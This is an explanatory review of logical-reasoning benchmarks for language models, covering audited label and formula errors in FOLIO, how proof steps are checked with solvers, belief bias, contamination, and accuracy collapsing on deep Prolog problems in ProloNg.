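In June 2026, Brunello and colleagues published a manual check of FOLIO's whole validation set. The two reviewers, a PhD student and a research fellow who had both taken courses in logic, each reviewed half of the material and then checked the other's half. In 9.1% of cases they disagreed about whether the official formula was correct, and in 10.2% about whether the English was ambiguous. They settled these cases by discussion, then ran a solver on the corrected formulas to check that they gave the corrected labels.

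They counted 275 entries, of which 73 were stories and 202 were conclusions:

- 117 entries (42.5%) had a wrong formula. In 29 of these the formula was malformed, for example because of a missing parenthesis, and in the other 88 it was well formed but didn't match the English.
- 49 entries (17.8%) had an ambiguous sentence. Most of these, 37, also had a wrong formula.
- 17 conclusions (8.4%) had the wrong label.

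The figure of 42.5% makes errors seem more common than they are, because a story counts as wrong if the formula for any one of its roughly six premises is wrong. Brunello and colleagues estimate that the 275 entries contain about 640 sentences. If each faulty entry has only one faulty sentence, 117 of the 640 sentences, or 18%, are wrong. The share is higher if some have several.

In the usual test, the model never sees the formulas, so a wrong formula costs it nothing unless the label is also wrong.

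### An error of each kind

#### A wrong formula

One story is about a school club whose members include Bonnie. Its last premise, shortened, is that Bonnie is either both engaged in school events and a student at the school, or neither. The official formula is:

InThisClub(bonnie) ∧ ¬((Attend(x, schoolEvent) ∧ VeryEngagedWith(bonnie, schoolEvent)) ⊕ (Studen(bonne) ∧ AttendSchool(bonnie)))

The overall structure is right, because ⊕ means "exactly one" and the ¬ in front changes this to "both or neither". But the formula has an x where "bonnie" should be, and no quantifier binds x. It also misspells "student" and "bonnie", and a solver would treat "bonne" as a different person.

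One of the questions is whether Bonnie often performs in school talent shows. Its official formula uses the predicate Perform, but the premises use PerformOftenIn instead, so a solver can't prove or disprove the conclusion.

The label is Unknown, which happens to be correct. In the English premises, club members who often perform are engaged in school events. If Bonnie often performs, the last premise makes her a student. Members who don't often perform are inactive in the community, inactive members chaperone high school dances, and chaperones are not students. If Bonnie doesn't often perform, she is neither a student nor engaged. Both cases are consistent, so a model that reads the English correctly is scored as correct despite the broken formulas.

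#### An ambiguous sentence

"Some" followed by a plural can mean "at least one" or "at least two". FOLIO's formulas are inconsistent about this. For the premise that some monitors in a lab are produced by a company called AOC, the official formula requires two different monitors:

∃x ∃y (LabMonitor(x) ∧ AOC(x) ∧ ¬(x = y) ∧ LabMonitor(y) ∧ AOC(y))

Other FOLIO formulas translate "some" with a single ∃x.

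A label can depend on whether "some" means at least one or at least two. If a story mentioned only one AOC monitor in the lab, the conclusion "some monitors in the lab are produced by AOC" would be True under the first reading and Unknown under the second.

Brunello and colleagues list five other recurring ambiguities. For example, "either … or" may or may not allow both options, and "if" sometimes means "if and only if". They chose one reading for each and marked the sentences so that other researchers can choose differently.

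#### A wrong label

*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) describes a wrong label in the validation set. The premises, reworded, are:

- All aliens are extraterrestrial.
- Anyone from Mars is an alien.
- No extraterrestrial is human.
- Everyone from Earth is human.
- Marvin cannot be from both Earth and Mars.
- If Marvin is not from Earth, he is extraterrestrial.

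The conclusion to be judged is "Marvin is an alien," and its official label is False. If Marvin is from Earth, he is human, so he is not extraterrestrial and not an alien. If he is from Mars, he is an alien. The premises allow both, so the label should be Unknown, and a model that answers Unknown is marked wrong.

The 2025 paper suggests that the mistake may have started with the fifth premise. The premise's official formula is ¬FromEarth(marvin) ∧ ¬FromMars(marvin), which means that Marvin is from neither place. This can't be the whole explanation, because the label should be Unknown even with the wrong formula. Marvin would be extraterrestrial and not from Mars, but the premises don't say that all aliens come from Mars. To get False, the annotator would also have had to infer "not an alien" from "not from Mars". This is denying the antecedent, the same fallacy that readers of the moth story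 are tempted to commit.

In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) found people confusing "not both" with "neither" elsewhere in FOLIO. They checked proofs from P-FOLIO, a companion dataset of human-written, step-by-step solutions to FOLIO's questions. According to one premise, a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The person writing the proof concluded that it was neither. Ansari and Liza attributed 21 of the 1,305 steps that a solver could check to faulty human reasoning of this general kind.

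### Do the other parts of FOLIO have similar errors?

Most published scores from the FOLIO paper are for the test set, which Brunello and colleagues did not audit. They point out that the dataset was split at random, so the error rates should be similar.

Other checks of the formulas support this. Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, ran a solver on the official formulas and confirmed the official label for 75.9% of the validation set and 67.3% of the training set. Ansari and Liza confirmed it for only 409 of 763 questions, or 54%, but they left out every question labelled Unknown. This lowers the confirmed share, because a garbled formula usually leads a solver to answer Unknown and so rarely contradicts that label. If all the Unknown questions had been included and confirmed, the share would have been about 69%, close to the 67.3% for the training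 set.

Ansari and Liza's program identified a likely cause for 208 of the 354 questions that failed. The most common, with 75 cases, was a predicate in the conclusion that never appears in the premises, as in the question about Bonnie's talent shows.

There is less evidence about labels outside the validation set. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) list seven training questions with annotation errors that they noticed while reviewing cases where their checking program disagreed with the official label. The list can't be used to estimate an error rate because it includes only errors noticed during that review.

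### How high could a perfect reasoner score?

A perfect reasoner would lose a mark on every question whose official label is wrong. With 17 wrong labels among 203 questions, it would score 186/203, or 91.6%.

About 2% of the questions also depend on knowledge the story doesn't state, like the assumption that James is an employee. A strictly literal reasoner would answer Unknown to these and score about 90%.

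A model with a score of 85% misses about 30 of the 203 questions. If it answers all 17 mislabelled questions correctly, they explain 17 of its misses, and 13 are left. But a model can also gain marks from wrong labels by making the same mistake as the annotator. Let e be the share of wrong labels, p the model's accuracy on the questions with correct labels, and r the share of wrong labels that its answers happen to match. Then:

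score = p(1 − e) + r·e

If 8.4% of the labels are wrong, a model that scores 85% answers 93% of the correctly labelled questions correctly if it never matches a wrong label, 88% if it matches half of them, and 84% if it matches all of them. A model that reasons well is more likely to match few of the wrong labels, unless its training data included the official answers.

Ambiguity could explain the remaining 13 misses. If a perfect reasoner picked the intended reading of an ambiguous question half the time, 27 questions, or 13% of the set, would have to depend on an ambiguous sentence to lower its score from 91.6% to 85%. The audit marked 17.8% of entries as ambiguous, but many of those ambiguities don't affect the label. For example, it hardly matters whether Peter's pets are "either monkeys or birds" in the inclusive or exclusive sense, since no reader expects a pet to be both. The audit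 doesn't count how many labels depend on the choice of reading.

Results on the 182-question selection also suggest that flaws in the test limit scores. All five models scored between 87.4% and 89.0% with Canoğlu and Qara's prover, compared with 76.4% to 85.2% using chain of thought. A model with the average prover score, 88.4%, misses 21 questions. In 2023, Olausson and colleagues found 16 ambiguous or faulty questions in the same selection, checking only those that GPT-4 missed with both of their methods. If the newer models miss the same 16, only about five of their 21 errors are on sound questions. This is a guess, because nobody has published a comparison of the newer models' errors with those 16 questions.

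The same experiment shows that 85% is not a hard limit, because the prover raised scores by finding proofs that the models had missed. The prover has not been tested in the same way with the largest models, which may already miss fewer proofs.

#### The experts' 96%

People trained in logic scored 95.98% in the tests by Han and colleagues, but if 8.4% of the labels are wrong, someone who reasons perfectly should score only about 92%.

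Two explanations are plausible. The questions the experts answered may have had fewer wrong labels than the validation set. Or the experts may have read the sentences as the annotators did and sometimes made the same mistakes, such as taking "not both" to mean "neither". In the second case, some of the gap between 85% and 96% would come from models reading the stories differently from people, and a stricter reader would score lower.

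If the first explanation is right, label errors account for less of the models' gap on the test set than the audit suggests. If the experts answered any of the 17 corrected questions, their individual answers would help decide between the two explanations.

### Scores on corrected labels

Scoring a model's answers against corrected labels would show directly how much the wrong labels matter. Brunello and colleagues have released 17 corrected labels, but no one seems to have published scores for leading models using them.

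The closest thing is the work by Ni, Xiao and Liang, who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025, on their own cleaned version of the validation set:

| Official label | Questions | Chain of thought | With a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73 | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| False | 61 | 44.3% | 77.0% |
| Uncertain | 69 | 84.1% | 91.3% |
| All | 203 | 73.9% | 86.7% |

Flaws in the test are clearly not the main problem for this model. With chain of thought, it missed 34 of the 61 False questions, twice the number of wrong labels found in the audit. With the solver, it got 20 more of the False questions right, which brought its overall score close to the 85% plateau.

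The cleaning is too limited to show how models would score with correct labels. Ni and colleagues found possible label errors in only 1.5% of the validation set, about three questions, compared with 17 in the audit. Their method explains much of the difference. When the solver's answer differed from the official label, two language-model programs revised the formulas until the two matched, which tends to confirm even wrong labels. The procedure also failed on 39 questions, which needed manual review, and the scores above still include all 203 questions.

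#### What improved by 11 to 23 points?

The audit contains another set of before-and-after figures, which are easy to mistake for FOLIO scores on corrected labels. Brunello and colleagues gave three models an English text and a list of predicates, and asked for a formula. An answer counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the official formula:

| Model | Original formulas | Corrected formulas |
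|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% |

The gains of 11 to 23 points are in translation accuracy, not in accuracy at choosing between True, False and Unknown. *HyperLogic* describes them as the effect of "corrected labels" on "measured accuracy", which readers could easily mistake for ordinary FOLIO scores. Because the audit changed 17 labels, it can't raise or lower any model's ordinary score by more than 8.4 points.

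Even if the scores are taken as a measure of translation, the gains may not come only from better answer keys. In the corrected version, the models also received a corrected list of predicates, without misspellings or duplicate names for the same property, which could have made the task easier.

### Papers use different parts of FOLIO

Scores on "FOLIO" come from at least three sets of questions:

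| Set | Questions | True / False / Unknown | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 226 | 87 / 78 / 61 | Han and colleagues |
| Validation set | 203 | 73 / 61 / 69 (cleaned version) | Kim and colleagues; Ni and colleagues |
| Selection from the validation set | 182 | 63 / 54 / 65 | Olausson and colleagues; Canoğlu and Qara |

The label mix has a small effect on the score. If Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on each label stayed the same across all three sets, its chain-of-thought score would be 72.2% on the test set, 73.9% on the validation set and 74.0% on the selection.

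The number of faulty questions could matter more, because the 182-question selection leaves out the 22 that Olausson and colleagues found faulty. If the eight of these whose formulas contradict their labels were all among the 17 wrong labels that the audit found, nine wrong labels would remain in the selection. A perfect reasoner would then score 95% on the selection, compared with 92% on the full validation set, so a score of 85% would be slightly less impressive on the selection.

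Grok 4.3's 85.2% on 182 questions and GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.0% on 200 don't show that the two models are equally good. The prompts and scoring also differed, and each score has a sampling error of about five points either way.

The names ProofWriter and PrOntoQA are even less specific, because researchers can draw samples of any size and, for PrOntoQA, generate new problems. Canoğlu and Qara used 225 ProofWriter questions and 200 from PrOntoQA. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses 3,000 open-world ProofWriter questions and 4,000 PrOntoQA questions. The released PrOntoQA problems stop at four or five steps, while the new ones go up to 64, so a score of 100% on the released problems is weak evidence of how a model would do on the new ones.

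## Does a correct answer show correct reasoning?

On a single question, a correct answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning, because it could be a lucky guess. Over many questions luck evens out, but a model can still be right for bad reasons. Its argument may contain a mistake that doesn't change the answer. It may also rely on how plausible the conclusion sounds, or reproduce the answer from its training data.

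### Checking an argument line by line

To check a written argument, researchers split it into steps, translate each step into a formula, and have a solver test whether the formula follows from what came before. Here is an invented example with five premises:

1. Every violinist reads music. ∀x (Violinist(x) → ReadsMusic(x))
2. Every pianist reads music. ∀x (Pianist(x) → ReadsMusic(x))
3. Every pianist owns a metronome. ∀x (Pianist(x) → OwnsMetronome(x))
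4. Every violinist owns a metronome. ∀x (Violinist(x) → OwnsMetronome(x))
5. Anna is a violinist. Violinist(anna)

The conclusion to judge is that Anna owns a metronome. Suppose a model answers True and gives this argument:

- a. Anna reads music. ReadsMusic(anna)
- b. Pianists read music, so Anna is a pianist. Pianist(anna)
- c. Pianists own metronomes, so Anna owns a metronome. OwnsMetronome(anna)

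The correct label is True, which follows from premises 4 and 5. Step a follows from premises 1 and 5. Step b is invalid because people who read music need not be pianists. This mistake, called affirming the consequent, infers "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q". Step c depends on step b, so the model reached the correct answer through an invalid argument.

A solver can easily fail to show how flawed this reasoning is. If it tests step c against all the premises, it finds the valid proof from premises 4 and 5 and accepts the step, even though the model never used premise 4. The check is stricter if the model has to name the lines each step relies on, as in PROOF-R1.

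### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Saparov and He designed PrOntoQA for this kind of check. Models imitate its simple sentences when they reason, so a program can turn each line back into a formula without a language model's help. In the story about Fae the cat, the question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. The program distinguishes several kinds of step, including these:

- **Correct:** cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore.
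- **Valid, with a step left out:** Fae is a cat, so Fae is not herbivorous.
- **Valid but misleading:** carnivores are mammals, so Fae is a mammal. This is true but doesn't help.
- **Invalid:** every carnivore is a cat.

They tested text-davinci-002, the best of their GPT-3 models, on five-step problems with invented categories. In these, 93.2% of its steps followed by the one inference rule that the dataset needs, and 5.9% were invalid. (Another 2.4% needed one extra rule. The published figures add up to slightly more than 100%.)

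When a proof failed, the model had usually first gone wrong by taking a valid but misleading step. In Fae's case, it might derive that Fae is a mammal, go on to vertebrates and animals, and never return to the question of herbivores. The longer it stayed off the right path, the less likely it was to come back. Neither taking a majority vote over several attempts nor giving examples that demonstrated backtracking removed the problem. Smaller models more often went wrong first by leaving out a step or making an invalid one.

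Saparov and He also compared the share of correct labels with the share of correct proofs in 48 experiments, each with 400 problems. The two agreed poorly when every step had to be of the ideal kind, and best under the most lenient standard, which allowed skipped steps and the extra rule. Saparov and He conclude that label accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning. The agreement is good evidence about averages on PrOntoQA, which they designed to have few shortcuts, but any particular correct answer may still have an incorrect proof.

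### Similar scores, different arguments

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng et al., December 2025) checked arguments in freer English. Ten models produced 10,830 arguments, one each for 1,083 problems from FOLIO, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA-OOD, an extension of PrOntoQA with more inference rules. GPT-4o translated the premises, steps and conclusion of each argument into formulas together, so that the same word would get the same predicate throughout. The solver Vampire then tested the steps.

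Some correct answers came from poor arguments. On one ProofWriter problem, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both gave the right label, but two of GPT-3.5's steps had no support in the story and a third contradicted it. On another, GPT-3.5 had to judge the statement "Fiona is not big". It proved that Anne is big and answered True, which was scored as correct because the statement about Fiona was true.

Conversely, GPT-4o correctly derived, step by step, that Bob is white, but then gave the wrong final answer. Label accuracy can therefore understate a model's reasoning as well as overstate it.

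The clearest difference was between reasoning models and ordinary ones. On PrOntoQA-OOD, the two groups had similar accuracy, but over 96% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were correct, had no faulty step and contained a complete proof. Llama 3.1 8B also had high accuracy, but its arguments often contained no valid proof. Accuracy could hardly distinguish the models on this dataset because every conclusion in it is True, so a program that always answers True scores 100%.

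These results probably overstate somewhat how well the models reason. Vampire checks whether each step follows from the story's premises, not whether it follows from the steps before it. In the example about Anna, it would reject step b and accept step c. Since step c is the conclusion, the method would count the argument as a valid proof with one harmless mistake.

### How reliable are the checks?

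These checks are only as reliable as the translation. In one FOLIO argument, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet. GPT-4o translated this as "every dog is a pet", which doesn't follow from the story, so the program marked a sound argument as flawed.

Such problems are much more common in FOLIO than in datasets written in simple English. Zheng and colleagues' method failed on 32% of the arguments for FOLIO, but on only about 1% of those for PrOntoQA-OOD and ProofWriter. They excluded these cases, so their FOLIO findings cover only about two thirds of the arguments.

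For the cases that remained, they judged the steps of 600 arguments by hand and compared three automatic checkers with their own verdicts. The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to the verdicts True, False and Unknown, however rare each one is:

| Checker | PrOntoQA-OOD | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and solver | 94.3 | 91.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 47.8 | 49.4 | 45.2 |
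| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 61.3 | 42.4 | 37.6 |

The two language models often rejected correct steps that left part of the inference unstated, and they confused False with Unknown. A few mistakes on a rare verdict can lower macro F1 a lot, so GPT-4o's score of 48 doesn't mean that it misjudged half of the steps. On a separate set of 200 PrOntoQA-OOD arguments, some with planted errors, GPT-4o classified 81% correctly, DeepSeek-R1 90%, and the solver method 99%.

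*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) tested a similar method outside logic datasets. A language model turns the text into a short Python program, and the solver Z3 determines whether the conclusion follows. The model may also add common knowledge that the text leaves unstated. The program raises an error if this added knowledge includes the conclusion itself, which prevents the simplest form of circular reasoning.

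Without added knowledge, the method agreed with about 95% of ProofWriter's labels. With added knowledge, it reached 71% on FOLIO using GPT-4o and 76% using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some FOLIO items need added knowledge because their English stories leave out facts. For instance, one set of official formulas states that Lily is a customer, but the English story doesn't. The story about James similarly leaves out that he is an employee.

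Pei and colleagues then used 240 answers that language models had written to general questions, with human verdicts on their logic. Half of the questions came from StrategyQA, whose wording is often vague, and half from MuSiQue, which asks for specific facts. For comparison, they also asked the same two models directly whether the reasoning was valid:

| Model | StrategyQA, asked directly | StrategyQA, with solver | MuSiQue, asked directly | MuSiQue, with solver |
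|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 59.2% | 55.0% | 74.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.8% | 68.3% | 64.2% | 78.3% |

On StrategyQA, using the solver made the verdicts less accurate. Much of the loss came from programs that failed to run, as 28% of GPT-4o's and 18% of Claude's did. When a program ran, the verdict was right about 83% of the time with either model.

Some of the disagreements on ProofWriter came from wrong labels in the dataset. Z3 found proofs for a few statements labeled Unknown, and Pei and colleagues confirmed by hand that such proofs were correct. When they stopped counting these cases as errors, every program that ran gave an acceptable answer. ProofWriter's own program applies rules only forwards, which would produce this kind of wrong label.

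### Proofs that need no translation

Having models write formal proofs directly avoids the translation problem. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) did this with 24 models in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, uses a proof language small enough to fit in the prompt. It covers only propositional logic and reasoning with equations, so it tests a narrower range of logic than FOLIO. In its main proof-writing tasks, the conclusion always follows from the premises, so the model must supply a proof and gets no credit for a label.

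On the easiest of these tasks, Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored each proof with both a strict checker and a lenient one. The strict checker rejected any deviation from the language's rules. The lenient one accepted slips such as a missing semicolon, or naming the left half of "A and B" when the proof needed the right half, but rejected inferences that did not follow.

| Model | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
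| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

The lenient checker raised scores by 19 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 60% under the strict checker, even though it had found a workable proof for nearly every problem. GPT-4o gained little from the lenient checker because most of its proofs had more serious faults.

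A harder task has 300 problems. Many of them are puzzles about coloring graphs or assigning pigeons to holes that a program has rewritten as plain logical formulas. Each line of a proof may draw any conclusion that follows from up to five earlier lines. Even strong models made elementary errors. GPT-5.2 concluded A15 from "A16 or A15", and Gemini 3.1 Pro affirmed the consequent, as the model did in the example about Anna.

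Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one faulty step from each logically flawed proof by the nine best models and asked the model that had written it whether the step was valid. The models rejected all 928 steps. They also gave counterexamples, so they were not simply rejecting steps by default. Most models rated the questions trivial or easy. The models could clearly apply the rules they had broken, so these were failures of performance more than of competence.

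One of the paper's figures overstates how common such errors are. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report a nearly 40% chance that a proof by GPT-5.2 conflicts with the model's own judgment of the steps. That number comes from an index with a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates small shares. The actual count is 58 of 300 proofs, or 19%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst of the nine models, it is 161 of 300, or 54%.

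Even a low error rate per line adds up over a long proof. GPT-5.2 made a logical error in about 0.9% of its lines and GPT-5 in about 4%. If errors hit lines independently, a 50-line proof would have a 63% chance of containing no logical errors if GPT-5.2 wrote it, and a 13% chance if GPT-5 did. But GPT-5.2's 138 errors were clustered in 58 proofs, so the real chances are probably better.

### Answering by plausibility

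People are more willing to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias. It is a content effect, meaning that the subject matter of a problem changes how well people reason about it. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), two studies from 2024 found similar effects in language models. Lampinen and colleagues found them in syllogisms and in the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues had models choose among several conclusions to a syllogism, and the models favored the plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises.

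For a logic test this matters most when plausibility and validity disagree. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each kind:

- All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow.
- All mammals walk, and whales are mammals, so whales walk. The conclusion is false, but it does follow.

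They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each, by replacing the nouns with invented words, by swapping the premises, and by doing both. They then asked 14 models whether the conclusion followed in each of the 160 items. Accuracy was on average 10.8 points higher on the items where validity and plausibility agreed:

| Model | Agree | Disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 |
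| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | +0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |

The large differences are misleading, however, because Poddar and colleagues counted all conclusions with invented words as unbelievable. Their totals imply that the "agree" group has 18 valid and 64 invalid syllogisms, while the "disagree" group has 58 valid and 20 invalid. A program that rejects every syllogism without reading it would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a 52-point difference that would look like belief bias.

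Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like that program, since it accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms. If it had rejected them at the same rate regardless of content, the difference would still have been about 43 points, so belief needs to explain only about four of the 47 points. The same calculation gives about 23 of the 32 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemma 3 27B instead accepted too many syllogisms, so its difference is negative.

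The best models score 98% or more on both groups, so neither kind of bias can affect their scores much. But these arguments have only two premises. On the longer problems of QMFOLBench, outside knowledge could still mislead DeepSeek-V3.2.

PrOntoQA allows a cleaner comparison because it poses the same kinds of problem with real, false and invented categories. In 2022, text-davinci-002 did slightly worse with false categories than with invented ones, and much better with real ones. World knowledge therefore raised its score on problems that agree with the real world.

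### Answers from the training data

Contamination means that test items were in a model's training data. A model may then remember the answer, or at least find the problem familiar. Researchers look for it in a few ways:

- They search the training data for long runs of words from the test. This is the most direct method, but the developers of leading models rarely publish their data.
- They give the model the beginning of a test item and see whether it continues word for word. Success is strong evidence of memorization. Failure proves little, since a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the question.
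- They compare the probability that the model assigns to the items in their published order with the probability for shuffled orders. A model that has never seen the file should have no preference.
- They write new items of the same kind and difficulty, and see whether the score drops.

FOLIO is open to contamination because its training and validation sets are public, along with their labels. Most scores from 2025 and 2026 are for the validation set. The test set is not public, as Pei and colleagues point out, so the older scores on it are less exposed.

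Still, the leading models can't be answering FOLIO's questions entirely from memory. A model that had memorized all the official labels would score 100%, because it would match even the wrong ones, and these models score about 85%. They may have memorized some of the answers. The wrong labels that Brunello and colleagues found could help to test this. If a model kept giving the official answer to questions like the one about Marvin, that would suggest memorization, although the model could also have made the same mistake as the annotator.

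Contamination normally raises scores, so it is a poor explanation for near-chance results. ChatGPT scored near chance on ProofWriter in 2023, although the dataset had been public since 2020. High scores on ProofWriter today are more open to doubt. But memorizing old test items can't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect score on QMFOLBench, because its problems were newly generated, though practice on similar problems may have helped.

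### Can flawed steps still be reasoning?

If a method keeps giving correct answers to new problems, it is fair to call it reasoning even when the written steps are imperfect. People leave out steps, misspeak and sometimes publish proofs with gaps that others can repair, and we don't conclude from this that they can't reason. A model's written steps also may not match the computation that produced its answer, so it may reach a conclusion soundly but explain it badly. A faulty explanation is therefore weaker evidence of faulty reasoning than it seems.

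Arkoudas and Batzoglou report a case that supports this view. Gemini 3.1 Pro received a list of formulas with meaningless names such as A13 and A14, and worked out that they described a graph-coloring problem. It then noticed four points that were all connected to one another, so three colors could not be enough, and built its proof on that. It reasoned this way on more than a dozen of the 70 coloring problems. The model was using knowledge from its training, but it first had to discover that the knowledge applied. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare this to the insight of a mathematician who recognizes a familiar problem in disguise.

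The main argument for checking a model's steps as well as its answer comes from mathematics, where a correct result with a faulty proof doesn't count as established, because the proof is what gives others a reason to believe it. Anyone who uses a model's argument, and not just its answer, needs the steps to be right. So does a user who has no answer key, since checking the steps may be the only way to find out whether the answer is correct.

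Whether correct answers show that a model can reason depends a good deal on how new the problems are. The BERT models trained on SimpleLogic, for instance, did much worse on problems from an unfamiliar generator. Success is much harder to explain by a statistical cue when the problems differ from the training problems in length, wording and origin.

Changing the premises is another good test. Deleting premise 4 from the story about Anna changes the label for "Anna owns a metronome" from True to Unknown. A model that had used that premise should change its answer, while one that had relied on the piano would still answer True. When Clark and colleagues ran a test of this kind on RuleTaker, RoBERTa sometimes kept its old answer. The test doesn't require written steps, so it also applies to models that give only a label.

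## Where do current models still fall to chance?

Current models fall to chance mainly on very long problems. In one 2026 test, most of the reasoning models did little better than a coin toss on logic programs with several hundred rules, even though each inference is easy. Scores on another new test, HyperLogic-Hard, are even lower, but they are not near chance because random guessing would score close to zero.

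### ProloNg: one missing fact among thousands

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, wrote their problems in Prolog, a programming language based on first-order logic. Code has no ambiguous sentences, and its meaningless names give a model no world knowledge to fall back on. They also give one example with a practical reading, about access to a company's computer systems:

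- Employees may access a system if they are approved for it and have completed security training.
- Employees are approved for a system if the system is authorized and they are verified.
- Employees are verified if they have passed a background check.
- Employees have passed a background check if someone has confirmed their identity.
- The HR portal is an authorized system, Alice has completed the training, and someone has confirmed her identity.

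Prolog works backwards from the query, which is whether Alice may access the HR portal. Alice needs approval and training, approval needs an authorized system and a verified employee, and so on until every branch ends in a fact. The longest branch uses four rules, so the depth is 4. If the last fact were about Bob instead of Alice, that branch would fail and the query would be unprovable.

The benchmark, ProloNg, has 100 random programs for each even depth from 0 to 22. Each program comes with one provable query and one that is unprovable because the generator corrupted a single fact. There are 2,400 queries in total, and chance accuracy is 50%. Each predicate has only one rule, so a model never has to choose between rules or backtrack. There is also no negation, so no program can entail that a query is false, and the choice is between what FOLIO labels True and Unknown.

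The programs grow much faster than their depth. These are medians:

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Goals in a full proof | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 21 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 229 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 1,557 | 17,059 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 5,604 | 62,071 |

A goal is a statement that the proof must establish, such as "Alice is verified". About half of the facts belong to the other query, but a proof needs every rule.

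Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. The models had no tools and could write at most 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models. All eight were nearly perfect on shallow programs, but most fell toward chance (50%) beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until depth 12, fell sharply between depths 14 and 16, and ended near chance. GPT-5.5 did well until depth 16 and still scored 67% at depth 20. With 200 queries per depth, that is almost five standard errors above chance.

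### The drift towards "unprovable"

The models near 50% were not choosing at random. Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not the query was provable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "unprovable" to 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. The Qwen3.5 models instead often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10.

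Many of the correct "unprovable" answers had the wrong reason behind them. GPT-5.5 gave 84 of these at depth 22. In 34 it named the spoiled fact, and in 21 it blamed something that was provable. The other 29 came with a vague explanation or none, which may be because OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning is public, only 11% of the 91 correct rejections mentioned the spoiled fact. (GPT-5.5 did the sorting, and the researchers checked a tenth of it by hand.)

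When GPT-5.5 rejected a provable query, it usually began the proof correctly but then wrongly reported that a necessary fact was missing from the program. One such error is enough to make the answer wrong, and these errors all bias the model toward rejecting queries.

A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Imagine a model that checks every goal, overlooks what it needs for one goal in a thousand, and answers "unprovable" whenever something seems to be missing. It gets all the unprovable queries right. It gets a provable query with n goals right with probability 0.999ⁿ, so its overall accuracy is

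(1 + 0.999ⁿ)/2

The imaginary model's accuracy is 90% at depth 10, 61% at depth 16 and 50% at depth 22. Even though it is just as good at each step in the longest program as in the shortest, its accuracy would still fall steeply to chance as depth increases. It would also answer "unprovable" more often and give right answers with wrong reasons.

### Is it the depth or the length?

In the main test, deeper programs are also longer, and the two are so closely correlated (0.97) that the results can't separate them. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about goals at different depths within each one. A query at depth 0 only asks whether a certain fact is in the program. These are the average scores of four open models:

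| Depth of the query | Program only as long as needed | Always about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Making the program longer lowered the score by 14 points at depth 0, where there is nothing to infer. Asking a deeper question about the same program lowered it by another 17 points. Depth and length therefore matter about equally, and the researchers reached the same conclusion in their statistical analysis.

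Unfinished answers may account for some of the 14 points, because two of the four models were the Qwen3.5 models that tend to run out of tokens. The experiment also stops at 2,600 tokens, so the balance could be different at 62,000. Older models gave a different result in *DeduCE* (2025). Their deductions became less consistent as the number of steps grew, but the length of the premises made little difference.

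### Depth 20 is not the same everywhere

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 99% and 97% on QMFOLBench, and their scores stayed stable even on its largest problems, which have a depth of 20. QMFOLBench and ProloNg define "depth" very differently, so these scores don't necessarily contradict the ProloNg results.

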